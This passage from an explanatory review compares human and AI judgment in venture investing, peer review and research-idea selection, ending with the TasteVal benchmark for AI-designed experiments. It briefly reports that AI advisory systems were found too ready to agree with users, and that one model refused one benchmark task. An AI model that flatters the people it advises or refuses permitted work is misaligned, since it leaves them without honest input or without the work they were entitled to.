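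The cleanest test would record a model's picks today and score them once the outcomes are known. None of these studies does this, and it would be slow for start-ups. Under VCBench's eight-year limit, a prediction about a company founded in 2026 couldn't be scored until 2034. It is much quicker to test the latest models, which are far more capable than the nine in VCBench, on the old profiles. But their training text is also more recent, so a higher score could come from better judgment or from more hindsight. Half of the VCBench profiles are now public, which adds to the risk, although the researchers keep the other half private for scoring new models.

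### What has been matched

Investment firms already use AI for initial screening. *Generative AI powered venture screening* describes a language model agent that sorted a database of 61,814 young companies into categories 537 times as fast as a human analyst, with comparable quality. The study did not measure whether the companies later succeeded. At the firms Hellmann and colleagues studied, people still make every final decision, partly because the institutions whose money these firms invest require a person to approve each investment.

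Hellmann and colleagues also argue that AI can't replace an investor's gut feeling, because a system that isn't sentient has no feelings. Their argument explains how investors reach a judgment but gives no reason to think the judgment is more accurate. The angels and Davenport's investors could use their gut feelings, and the algorithms still found weak companies among the ones they backed. The experienced, less biased angels who beat the algorithm are better evidence for human intuition.

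In these studies, algorithms using recorded facts about past companies have matched or beaten typical investors at ranking companies for a first look and at spotting weak ones. The evidence that they can find the rare big winners is weaker. The French algorithm only tied with investors on exits, and language models seemed to do better than investors on VCBench but may have benefited from hindsight. This weaker evidence matters because, by Lyonnet and Stern's estimates, missing the best companies costs investors far more than backing bad ones.

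## What do rare successes, access and persuasion leave to the investor?

Investors can concede that algorithms pick successful companies more often than they do and still deny that this produces a better fund. A few companies produce most of the returns in venture capital, so a fund's result may depend on whether it holds one of them.

Suppose that of 100 start-ups, one returns 100 times the money invested in it, ten return three times, and the other 89 return nothing. Three funds each divide their money equally among 20 of these companies. The first is good at finding ordinary successes but never finds the outlier. The second holds fewer ordinary successes but has a 30% chance of holding the outlier. The third chooses at random.

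| Fund | Ordinary successes held | Chance of the outlier | Return without the outlier | Return with it | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0% | 0.9 | – | 0.9 |
| Second | 2 | 30% | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Random | 2 on average | 20% | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.3 |

The first fund has the most successful companies but is the only one with an expected loss. Another ordinary success would add 0.15 to its expected return, and each additional percentage point in its chance of holding the outlier would add 0.05. A selection method that finds one more ordinary success therefore reduces the expected return if it also lowers the chance of holding the outlier by more than three percentage points.

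But the example assumes that the first fund has no chance of holding the outlier. If it had the same 20% chance as the random fund, its expected return would be 1.9, slightly better than the second fund's. So the objection holds only if the algorithm selects outliers less often than chance, or if investors are much better than chance at finding them.

Real returns are skewed. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) traced the careers of 100,000 people at American venture firms and found that the most successful 5% of investors made about 90% of the net profits. At the Chicago firm that Jang and Kaplan studied, one company sold for almost 70 times what the firm had put in. If the firm's stakes were all the same size, that sale brought in about a quarter of the value of its 89 investments with known returns. The company had raised less than $1 million, so it would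 count as a failure by the fundraising measures used to judge the firm's choices.

But ordinary successes matter more in practice than in the example. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018) cites earlier research that found a high correlation between a fund's returns and the share of its companies that went public or were acquired.

### Why a track record reveals so little

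The second fund's manager is skilled, yet seven times out of ten her fund returns 0.3, the same as an unskilled investor's fund typically returns without the outlier. Suppose ten investors in 100 have her skill, the other 90 choose at random, and each runs five such funds in a career. About five of the skilled investors will hold two or more outliers, but so will about 24 of the unskilled ones. Anyone who hires from this group of apparent stars will therefore choose an unskilled investor about five times in six. It would take about 110 funds to reliably distinguish a 30% chance of holding an outlier from a 20% chance. Showing that an algorithm has or lacks this skill would be just as hard.

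The concentration of profits isn't evidence of skill either. If all the funds in the example chose at random, the one-fifth that happened to hold the outlier would still make nearly all the profit.

### Can investors recognise the big winners?

Jang and Kaplan cite a 2014 study by Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf of a successful venture firm that scored companies when it invested in them. The scores were unrelated to how the investments did. The firm had already selected all these companies, which left less room for the scores to show skill. But the reply on investors' behalf requires that they can tell a future giant from a merely good company.

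The Chicago firm did better, though the evidence is weaker for the companies that raised the most. Of the companies it backed, 13% raised at least $25 million, compared with 5% of those it scored and turned down and 3% of those it didn't score. For at least $50 million, the shares were 4%, 2% and 1%. The 4% represents only five companies, and the differences at this level are not statistically significant.

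Jang and Kaplan also found that companies with high scores for both product and market were more likely to raise $10 million or $25 million than the companies the firm chose. The firm might have picked more of the larger successes by applying a simple rule to its own scores. But Jang and Kaplan tried several combinations of scores on the same companies, so the best combination may have done well partly by luck.

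The most direct evidence for a human talent comes from angel investors. *Managing the Unknowable* (Huang and Pearce, 2015) combined interviews and other fieldwork with a field experiment and a test over time. The angels expected to lose their whole stake in most companies and looked for the rare one that would be extraordinarily profitable. They used both formal analysis and intuition, and followed their intuition when the two conflicted. Their assessments of the entrepreneur predicted which ventures would be extraordinarily profitable four years later.

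The selection studies cannot easily measure this kind of success. The finding also conflicts with the Chicago results, in which the team's score did not predict the larger sums. The two studies covered different investors and used different criteria, and a structured score for founders' experience and skills may miss what an angel senses in a meeting. But a formula could use the angel's assessment as a cue, so the assessment's success is better evidence that angels can read people than that their intuition should overrule the analysis.

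In *Trusting Your Gut Feel*, Huang writes that investors' gut feel came from experience and that they could not pass it on. When they tried to justify it to someone else, they talked themselves out of the right decision. If so, asking investors for their reasons is a bad way to capture their taste. A model of the investors' judgments avoids this problem, but it would still need a record of what they noticed about the founder.

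### Early success and better access

Venture firms that do well tend to keep doing well. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Kaplan and Schoar that found a correlation of nearly 0.7 between the returns of a venture firm's consecutive funds. The obvious explanation is that some firms are better at picking companies.

To test this, Nanda and colleagues studied American venture investments made between 1961 and 2008. IESE (2019), the business school where co-author Samila works, reports that there were 46,013. About 20% of the investments ended with the company going public. Each additional public offering among a venture firm's first ten investments predicted that the share of its later investments going public would be 1.6 percentage points higher. About half of this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared investments made in the same year, state, industry and stage of company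 growth.

They then estimated each firm's early success from how other firms had done in the same places and years. An investor who funded Californian software companies in a good year gets a high estimate, however well she chose among them. These estimates predicted later success as strongly as the firms' actual early records did, so skill at choosing particular companies seems to explain little of the persistence. Successful firms were also no better than other firms at choosing promising industries and regions when they entered ones that were new to them.

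After an early success, these firms had access to different deals. They invested alongside more partners and moved away from first funding rounds, where it is hardest to judge a company. Controlling for these changes removed most of the remaining persistence. Start-up founders who can choose among investors have little to go on except reputation, and David Hsu found that they accept a lower price from a more prestigious firm. A lucky start can therefore attract better companies to an investor, and their success then seems to confirm her taste.

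The study measures success by public offerings, which are far more common than the one-in-a-hundred outlier in the example, so it could miss a rare talent for picking outliers. There is also evidence that individual investors differ. Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf's *Is the VC Partnership More than the Sum of its Partners?* tracked investors as they moved between firms and estimated that the partner matters two to five times as much as the firm in explaining performance. But partners who move take their reputations and contacts with them, as well as their judgment.

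Jackson and Strebulaev isolated the effect of reputation using the Midas List, *Forbes*'s annual ranking of 100 top venture capitalists. They reconstructed the ranking and compared investors who narrowly made the list with those who narrowly missed it. Making the list raised an investor's success rate over the next few years by about 10% relative to the average. The gain came from new investments, not from companies the investors already held. Since being listed can't improve an investor's judgment, this suggests that it gave them better access to deals.

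The gain is only 0.13 extra successes per investor, so this kind of fame can't explain most of the concentration in profits. The reconstruction also correctly predicted which American investors were on the list only about 60% of the time, so it's unclear who narrowly made the list and who narrowly missed it. Jackson and Strebulaev think lasting differences in skill matter too, because investors with five past successes are about seven percentage points more likely to succeed with their next company. They can't tell whether these investors pick better companies or help them more.

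### Picking without access

Anyone can buy a listed share, so mutual funds let us study picking separately from access. Nanda and colleagues note that performance hardly persists among mutual funds, as we would expect if access explains much of the persistence in venture capital.

In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) measured how much of a fund manager's trading a machine could predict, using data on 1,706 actively managed American share funds from 1990 to 2023. For each fund, they trained a neural network on 20 quarters of holdings and on data about the fund, the companies, competing funds and the economy. The network then predicted, over the next eight quarters, whether the manager would add to each holding, reduce it, or leave it within 1% of its size. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the manager's most common action.

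The network models a fund manager's judgment, so any valid knowledge the model lacks would show up in the trades it gets wrong. The least predictable fifth of managers beat similar funds by 0.36% over the following year, and the most predictable fifth trailed them by 0.42%. Within portfolios, the holdings on which the network was wrong returned 7.98% a year, compared with 7.07% for the others. Cohen told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that the trades the model can't predict are "where genuine alpha lives", alpha being return beyond what the risks taken would explain.

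That goes further than the results. Reuter (2025), in *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, points out that the 71% covers only the direction of trades, not their size or timing, so it overstates how much of the job a machine could copy. He also doubts that unpredictable trades reflect skill or effort. For instance, a manager who drifts away from the fund's stated style could look both unpredictable and successful when compared with similar funds. But the gap between the most and least predictable managers remained after adjustment for standard risk factors, which weakens this explanation.

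Another problem with the comparison within portfolios is that it pools shares that managers unexpectedly bought with shares they unexpectedly sold. If a share rises after an unexpected sale, the manager made a mistake, but the rise still counts in favour of the unpredicted group. The result may therefore reflect which shares are hard to predict more than how good the managers' decisions were. A better network may also be able to predict trades that this one missed.

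### What happens when firms adopt data tools

The worked example depends on whether algorithms steer venture firms away from outliers, a question studied by the finance researcher Maxime Bonelli. He measured how familiar each start-up's business was by comparing the text of its business description with descriptions of earlier venture-backed companies in its industry.

Bonelli reports in *Data-driven Investors* that venture capital firms that adopted data tools moved towards familiar businesses and became better at avoiding failures among them. They also became less likely to back rare breakthroughs, which he defines in an HEC Paris interview, *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, as companies that go public or obtain highly cited patents.

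Firms that adopt such tools may already differ from those that don't. To account for this, Bonelli used the arrival of Amazon's cloud computing service, which made software companies cheaper to start. Investors in the affected industries then had more companies to screen, and so more reason to automate, whatever their earlier preferences.

This is the best evidence for the investors' reply, because it concerns what firms did with real money. His explanation is that past data help predict how companies like earlier ones will do, but are of little help in predicting breakthroughs. The choice of criterion may also matter, because a model trained to predict survival will favour safe businesses even if the data contain some signs of exceptional ones. A model could be trained on outliers instead, but this is difficult because if one company in 100 is an outlier, a database of 10,000 contains only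 100 examples.

Bonelli's work won a prize in 2022, so it concerns older tools than today's language models. It is still an open question whether language models recognise breakthroughs any better.

Data tools can also widen a firm's search. Crumling (2024) found that firms which adopted them became more likely to invest outside their usual networks, in areas with little history of venture capital, though a firm can do this and still favour familiar kinds of business. A wider search matters because investors can't pick companies they never see. The Chicago firm tried to see every Midwestern start-up that wanted early funding, but saw only six of the 14 that later reached a value of $1 billion.

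### Conviction, winning deals and helping founders

Nearly all the firms Hellmann and colleagues interviewed leave the final decision to people. Several had considered letting an AI cast an advisory vote but found the systems too fragile or too ready to agree.

Hellmann and colleagues expect two human abilities, gut feeling and what they call socially grounded conviction, to set firms apart in making decisions. An investor with such conviction forms a strong belief from limited information, partly through a network of experts, and is willing to act on it and risk her reputation. Conviction is only partly prediction, because she can persuade hesitant colleagues and answer to the people whose money she invests even when she is wrong about the company.

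The interviewees described gut feeling more as pattern recognition than as an emotion, based on experience and on details that seldom get into a database. Part of the obstacle is therefore missing records, which firms have begun to collect. Some analyse meeting transcripts to see how founders explain trade-offs and respond to criticism, although the interviewees considered these signals fragile. The interviews did not test whether conviction or gut feeling improves returns.

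Besides picking companies, an investor has to persuade founders to take her money and then help them succeed. Founders may still prefer a person for both even if a machine picks better companies, so their preference isn't evidence that investors' judgment is hard to automate. In a survey that Jang and Kaplan cite, venture capitalists rated selecting companies as more important to their success than finding deals or helping companies afterwards. Andreessen's claim that persuading and helping founders is the larger part of the job therefore isn't obviously right.

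One firm in the interviews has separated these tasks almost completely. It has no investment committee and invests only when several AI models agree. It never leads a funding round and instead joins other investors on terms fixed in advance. Its models use the records of the company's earlier investors rather than the founders' characteristics, which the firm considers too noisy. The firm has automated its own decision, but it still relies on other investors to choose companies first and to negotiate with the founders.

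## Can anyone tell in advance which research ideas will succeed?

Unlike companies, research ideas have no sale price, so studies of scientific judgment use substitute measures of success: whether a method beat its rivals in experiments, how often other researchers cited the paper, or which journal published it. Most of this evidence is about strategic taste, the choice of which ideas deserve time and money. Forecasting the result of a particular experiment is closer to tactical taste.

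### Do reviewers agree?

The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, have twice tested their reviewers by sending about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021 they disagreed about 203 of 882, or 23%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Committees that chose papers by lottery at the same acceptance rate would have disagreed about 35%.

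Two committees that each reject three-quarters of papers will often agree on a rejection by chance, so whether they agree on the accepted papers is more informative. In both years, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. The table shows how that share would have changed in 2021 under a stricter or looser standard.

| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Share the other committee rejected | Share expected from a lottery |
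|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for special presentation | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All accepted papers except borderline ones | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| All accepted papers | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| All accepted papers plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The two committees agreed on the best papers little more than they would have by chance. One chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Such low agreement is a serious weakness if a few ideas are worth far more than all the rest.

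In a survey at the same conference, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, so careless reviewing can't be the whole explanation for disagreement. The two committees agreed about as well as co-authors do. Their average scores correlated 0.59, which by the conversion used earlier for the hiring studies means they would have put two randomly chosen papers in the same order about 70% of the time.

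Grant reviewers judge plans rather than the finished papers that NeurIPS reviewers see. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), following the agency's own procedure. The reviewers showed essentially no agreement about which applications were better. But the NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were trying to separate good applications from slightly better ones. They would probably have agreed more if some of the applications had been weak.

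### How disagreement limits validity

Suppose a committee's score combines an opinion that any competent committee would share with noise that depends on who happened to review the paper. If two committees' scores correlate at 0.59, the shared opinion accounts for 59% of the variation in scores. The rest is noise, which is unrelated to the paper's later importance. Even if the shared opinion predicted that importance perfectly, one committee's score would correlate with it at only √0.59, or about 0.77.

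The measure of success is noisy too, since luck affects how many citations a paper gets. The general formula is:

measured validity = true validity × √(reliability of the judgment × reliability of the criterion)

If reviewers' shared opinion has a true validity of 0.5, the panel's scores have a reliability of 0.59, and the measure of later success has a reliability of 0.6, the measured validity is 0.5 × √(0.59 × 0.6), or about 0.30. Reviewers can therefore know a good deal collectively even when their scores correlate weakly with later success, but a funder that relies on one panel still gets a validity of only about 0.30.

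The formula gives no value to whatever is peculiar to one committee's judgment. That is slightly unfair, because one reviewer may spot a fatal flaw that everyone else missed. Averaging more reviewers dilutes such a rare insight along with the noise, and it doesn't correct errors that all the reviewers share.

### Do reviewers' scores predict success?

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, compared the papers' review scores with their later citations. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers published elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. The reviewers could recognise weak papers but couldn't rank good ones. Algorithms for assessing start-ups were also better at spotting weak companies than big winners.

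Two studies of NIH grants seem to disagree about how well peer review scores predict a grant's productivity. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after controlling for the applicant's record and institution. In *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants with scores in the top 20%, roughly the range in which funding decisions are now made, and found that scores within that range predicted productivity poorly.

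Both studies can be right. With 100,000 grants, even a correlation of 0.1 is easy to detect, but a panel relying on it would pick the more productive of two grants only 53% of the time. Reviewers' scores can therefore contain real information and still be nearly useless for choosing between two strong applications. Neither study shows how the rejected applications would have turned out, which is the selective labels problem again.

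Experts did much better in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), in which Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to forecast how 15 incentives would affect online workers' effort on a dull typing task. The average forecast was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Academics with more citations or higher rank were no more accurate. Non-experts made larger errors but ranked the incentives about as well as the academics did.

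This task was easier than reviewing a grant because the forecasters knew exactly what the experiment was, had already seen the results of three of its conditions, and were all asked to predict the same number. The average forecast did well, which suggests that much of the individual forecasters' error was noise.

### Models that predict experimental results

Language models can learn this kind of forecasting too. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' predictions for social science experiments reached correlations near 0.85.

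BrainBench, which Luo and colleagues published in 2024, was an early test in the natural sciences. They took abstracts of neuroscience papers and made a second version of each with altered results. Human experts and language models had to identify the original. The models picked the version whose text they scored as more predictable and were right about 81% of the time, compared with 63% for the experts.

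Both versions in a BrainBench question describe the same study with the same method, so the benchmark does not test whether anyone can choose between ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, also consider its task easy. Their harder task is to predict which of two methods for the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, will do better on a set of standard tests.

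They took pairs of methods and their results from AI conference papers. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, so they had been tested under the same conditions. Each pair had results from at least three tests, and the winner was the method that did better on most of them. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which means training the existing model further, on 6,000 pairs labelled with the winner. A second component searched for related papers and summarised them.

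The test set had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training text ends. The search covered only papers from before that date. The fine-tuned system was right on 77% of the pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning.

That comparison overstates what fine-tuning taught the model about research. Wen and colleagues showed the model each pair in both orders and counted a changed answer as wrong. A model that changed its answer on 30% of pairs but was right on three-quarters of the rest would score 52.5%, which looks like guessing. Some of the gain may come from learning to answer consistently. The models tested without fine-tuning also date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do without it.

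For the human comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, judged 45 pairs from their own specialities. Five people judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it.

| Judge | Pairs correct, out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
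| Fine-tuned system | 29 | 64.4% |

The system beat the experts' majority vote by seven pairs, which could be luck. The experts' failure to beat a coin flip is more striking. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, but five people flipping coins would agree with theirs 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts toward the majority. Unlike DellaVigna and Pope's forecasters, the experts had almost no shared opinion for a majority vote to reveal.

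Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system relied on superficial clues. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea did not lead the system to pick it. The system somewhat favoured longer and more complicated ideas, but it was less easily misled by impressive mathematics than the experts were. A language model wrote the descriptions of the methods from papers that included the results. It was told to leave the results out, but its wording may still have hinted at them.

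The best protection against leaked answers is to test the system on unpublished ideas. Wen and colleagues had 33 comparisons of unpublished ideas, and the system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its outcomes from public leaderboards, which rank methods by test score. Small fine-tuned models again matched or beat the leading general ones. Both studies use objective results, so of these tests they come closest to predicting whether an idea works. But a method can win on standard tests without mattering to anyone, and leaderboards can't rank a new question or a new way of measuring something, because there is nothing comparable to rank it against.

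### Models that predict citations

Citations exist for almost every paper, whatever its subject, so they offer far more training data. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, but one had clearly been cited more. A model read the titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and chose a paper. Training rewarded it for choosing the more cited one.

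The researchers trained several models this way. The best one's accuracy on 904 pairs of papers from 2025 rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. To rule out the possibility that it remembered the papers, they separately tested it on 194 pairs published after its release, where training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%. The model also improved at comparing papers linked to the same computer scientist, so it was not just recognising famous authors' work. Training helped less in unfamiliar fields such as biology, where accuracy rose from 65.0% to 70.6%.

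These figures are for easy pairs. In the 2025 test, one paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other, whereas a researcher often has to choose between ideas of similar promise. The study had no human judges, so it can't show whether the model is better than a scientist at this task.

A more basic problem is that abstracts usually report results, whereas researchers need taste to choose ideas before they have results. A model that predicts many citations based on the phrase "our method halves the error rate" is evaluating a finished paper.

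TastyBench ranked 38 reinforcement learning papers from early 2024 by how quickly they gained citations, then asked models to compare the papers in pairs based only on the core idea of each abstract. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly, even though the papers were old enough that the models' training data could have covered them. Longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. When Gemini was given the full introduction and methods sections, which often discuss the findings, its ranking had a correlation of 0.53 with the citation ranking.

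With only 38 papers, a correlation below about 0.3 can't be distinguished from zero, so the models may have had some ability that the test was too small to detect. TastyBench also didn't compare the models with humans. Still, the contrast with Tong and colleagues' results suggests that models get much of their accuracy from how a finished paper describes the work.

Even a perfect forecast of citations would miss part of what makes research valuable. A minor paper on a fashionable topic can collect more citations than an important one on a neglected topic because more people are writing about the first. Comparing papers within a subfield reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since subfields have fashions too. Some important papers also go unnoticed for years. The 2025 papers had at most about 18 months to collect citations, so a model that does well on them is predicting early popularity.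 Using it to choose problems would steer researchers towards topics that are already popular.

### Models that predict editors' decisions

Gong and colleagues judged research ideas by the prestige of the journals that published them. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers and used a language model to turn articles into short pitches that omitted author and journal names. They then fine-tuned other models to predict each pitch's tier, using roughly 2,000 to 5,600 pitches per field, and tested them on articles published after June 2025. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for random guessing.

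For the human comparison, 48 journal editors and editorial board members rated the same 120 management research pitches as 174 junior researchers.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Eleven leading general models, on average | 31.1% |
| Individual editors and board members, on average | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority vote of editors and board members | 41.6% |
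| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out ties, so they cover fewer pitches than the other rows. The editors and board members also gave only about three ratings per pitch. But the junior researchers gave 21 per pitch and did no better, so noise can't be the main reason people scored poorly.

Part of the reason may be that people and models drew the lines between tiers in different places. The editors and board members agreed on the exact tier barely more often than chance would predict, but they agreed moderately on which pitches were better. One general model, Claude Opus 4.6, put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. When models only had to pick which of two pitches came from the better journal, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time without fine-tuning and 84.3% with it. It could therefore rank ideas fairly well before fine-tuning, and much of what it lacked was information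 about where the tier boundaries lay. The 59.2% probably exaggerates the model's advantage over people in judging ideas, though people did not take the paired test.

The fine-tuned models may also have learned to recognise journals. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models scored near chance, and would have done better if surface clues revealed the tier. But fine-tuning can teach a model which topics go with which tier in this particular test, which an untrained model has had no chance to learn. The sociology journals, for example, include some on tourism and hospitality, and the lowest tier was partly for journals that did not quite belong to the field. A model could learn to give anything about hotels a low rating without judging the idea itself. Models trained on management papers averaged only 32% to 38% in the other fields, which fits this explanation, though standards may also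 differ between fields.

The pitches also differed somewhat from the ideas in their original state. One published example, about a study of job applicants who list video gaming on their résumés, includes the experimental design and a hint of the finding.

The fine-tuned models' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. The tenth of their predictions with the highest confidence were 94.6% correct on average across the eight fields. The editors' and board members' confidence had no reliable relation to their accuracy, as Kahneman and Klein would have expected.

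A model trained on journal tiers also learns the editors' mistakes. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it may inherit a preference for incremental work and established approaches. If editors tend to reject unusual ideas, the model will learn to rate such ideas as weak, and doing so will raise its score on a test meant to measure taste. In effect, it models the judgment of a whole profession, which removes individual quirks but keeps the prejudices that editors share.

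Making a model explain its judgments can make it less accurate. In Gong and colleagues' management test, a model trained to reason in words before answering scored 40.3%, well below the models trained to give only the answer. Wen and colleagues found that training on written reasoning removed the benefit of fine-tuning. Both results are what one would expect if the skill is tacit. But Wen and colleagues' training explanations came from a model that could barely do the task, which may be why they didn't help. Tong and colleagues' model also wrote out its reasoning and still improved, so explanation doesn't always reduce accuracy.

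### What happens when researchers carry out the ideas

Many studies of AI-written ideas only ask experts how good the ideas are. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang tested that method in two stages. In the first, experts rated proposals for AI research without knowing which came from researchers and which came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel than the researchers'.

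In the second stage, described in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a different, randomly assigned idea. People had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. They could adjust details such as the choice of data but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing whether a person or the AI had come up with the idea. The table gives average scores out of 10 for the 43 ideas.

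| Rating | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas, which had scored higher than the human ones on all four measures, now scored lower on all of them. With so few ideas, the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the AI's ideas fell significantly more than the human ones on every measure.

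Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. Once there were results, they could see that it didn't, or that the plan lacked a proper comparison. The AI also proposed impressive but impractical experiments, such as recruiting native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers. The researchers replaced human raters with automatic scoring in six of the AI's ideas and in none of the ideas written by people. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusion.

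The scores of individual ideas before and after the experiments correlated only 0.02 for the human ideas and 0.17 for the AI's. The average effectiveness score for the human ideas barely changed, so the experts were right about those ideas as a group even though they couldn't tell which ones would work. But with only 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, correlations of up to about 0.4 could easily go undetected, and the later ratings are noisy too, so the experts may have had a modest ability to pick out the better ideas.

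Expert ratings of untested ideas are therefore both noisy and biased in favour of the AI's ideas. Adding reviewers would reduce the noise but not the bias. A model trained to earn high ratings would learn to write proposals that reviewers like, with whatever features led them to overrate the AI's proposals here.

Using AI judges instead of people doesn't solve this. Tong and colleagues used their citation model to train a second model to propose research ideas. Three language models then voted on which of two ideas would be cited more, and they preferred the trained model's proposals to those of the untrained version about 80% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals to check these votes. The same three judges were 84% accurate at predicting citations for real papers, but they may be less accurate on AI proposals, because Si and colleagues' reviewers misjudged AI ideas in a way that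 they didn't misjudge human ones.

The AI ideas in Si and colleagues' study came from a 2024 model and were all about prompting language models, so the study is better evidence about expert ratings than about the quality of AI ideas today. Si and colleagues suggest scoring ideas by what happens when someone carries them out. That took about 100 hours of skilled work per idea in 2025, but it takes much less human work if AI agents can run the experiments.

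## Can AI systems choose questions and experiments themselves?

In the second half of 2026, several groups tested AI models on experiments and questions the models had chosen themselves. The best models now match or beat human experts at choosing experiments for a problem someone else has defined. The evidence that they can choose good problems is much weaker.

### How TasteVal separates taste from coding

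*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures tactical taste by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given result. Its eight tasks are typical of AI development, such as selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that no model can learn the solutions, but they published a task they had decided not to use.

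In that task, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score measures how well the trained model predicts clean text, averaged over the languages. An equal split would give each language about 55 million tokens, but the raw text has only 12 million in Zulu. The researcher must decide whether to repeat the Zulu pages four or five times or give Zulu a smaller share, and how strictly to filter out spam and cookie notices. Each experiment trains the model on one selection and measures how well that selection works.

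Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two AI agents, so that a model with poor taste can't make up for it by coding well:

1. The model being tested acts as the Researcher. It studies the task and describes an experiment in words, but can't write or run the code.
2. Another model checks the description, partly to make sure that it doesn't leave research decisions to the Coder.
3. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single H100 (a powerful AI chip) and reports the results.
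4. The Researcher interprets the report and designs the next experiment. The run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall.

The Researcher sees its scores on one set of data, but its final score comes from another set that it never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts used the same Coder and had the same budgets, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task. The baseline is the best of their attempts, whereas a model's result is its average over six attempts.

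The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the chip time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. If a model uses all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert reached in 10, its multiplier is 0.25. They combine tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 and 0.25 on two tasks average to 1.

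### Two measures of progress

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's pay. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of about 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), a rate equivalent to 16-fold growth in a year.

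Final scores have risen much more slowly. Measured as a fraction of the expert's score, they have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration. The two measures differ because extra computing helps less and less as a run goes on. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model with a final score of 0.9 has 90% of the expert's score but a compute multiplier of only 0.5. If its successor reaches 1.0, the score rises by a ninth while the multiplier doubles. The multiplier is more useful for estimating how much computing a lab could save, and the final score is more useful for estimating how much its results would improve.

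The 2.30 is also an average of very uneven results. A model's multipliers can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so another set of eight tasks could give quite a different figure. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's multiplier. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, but excluding that task for all models barely changes its own result.

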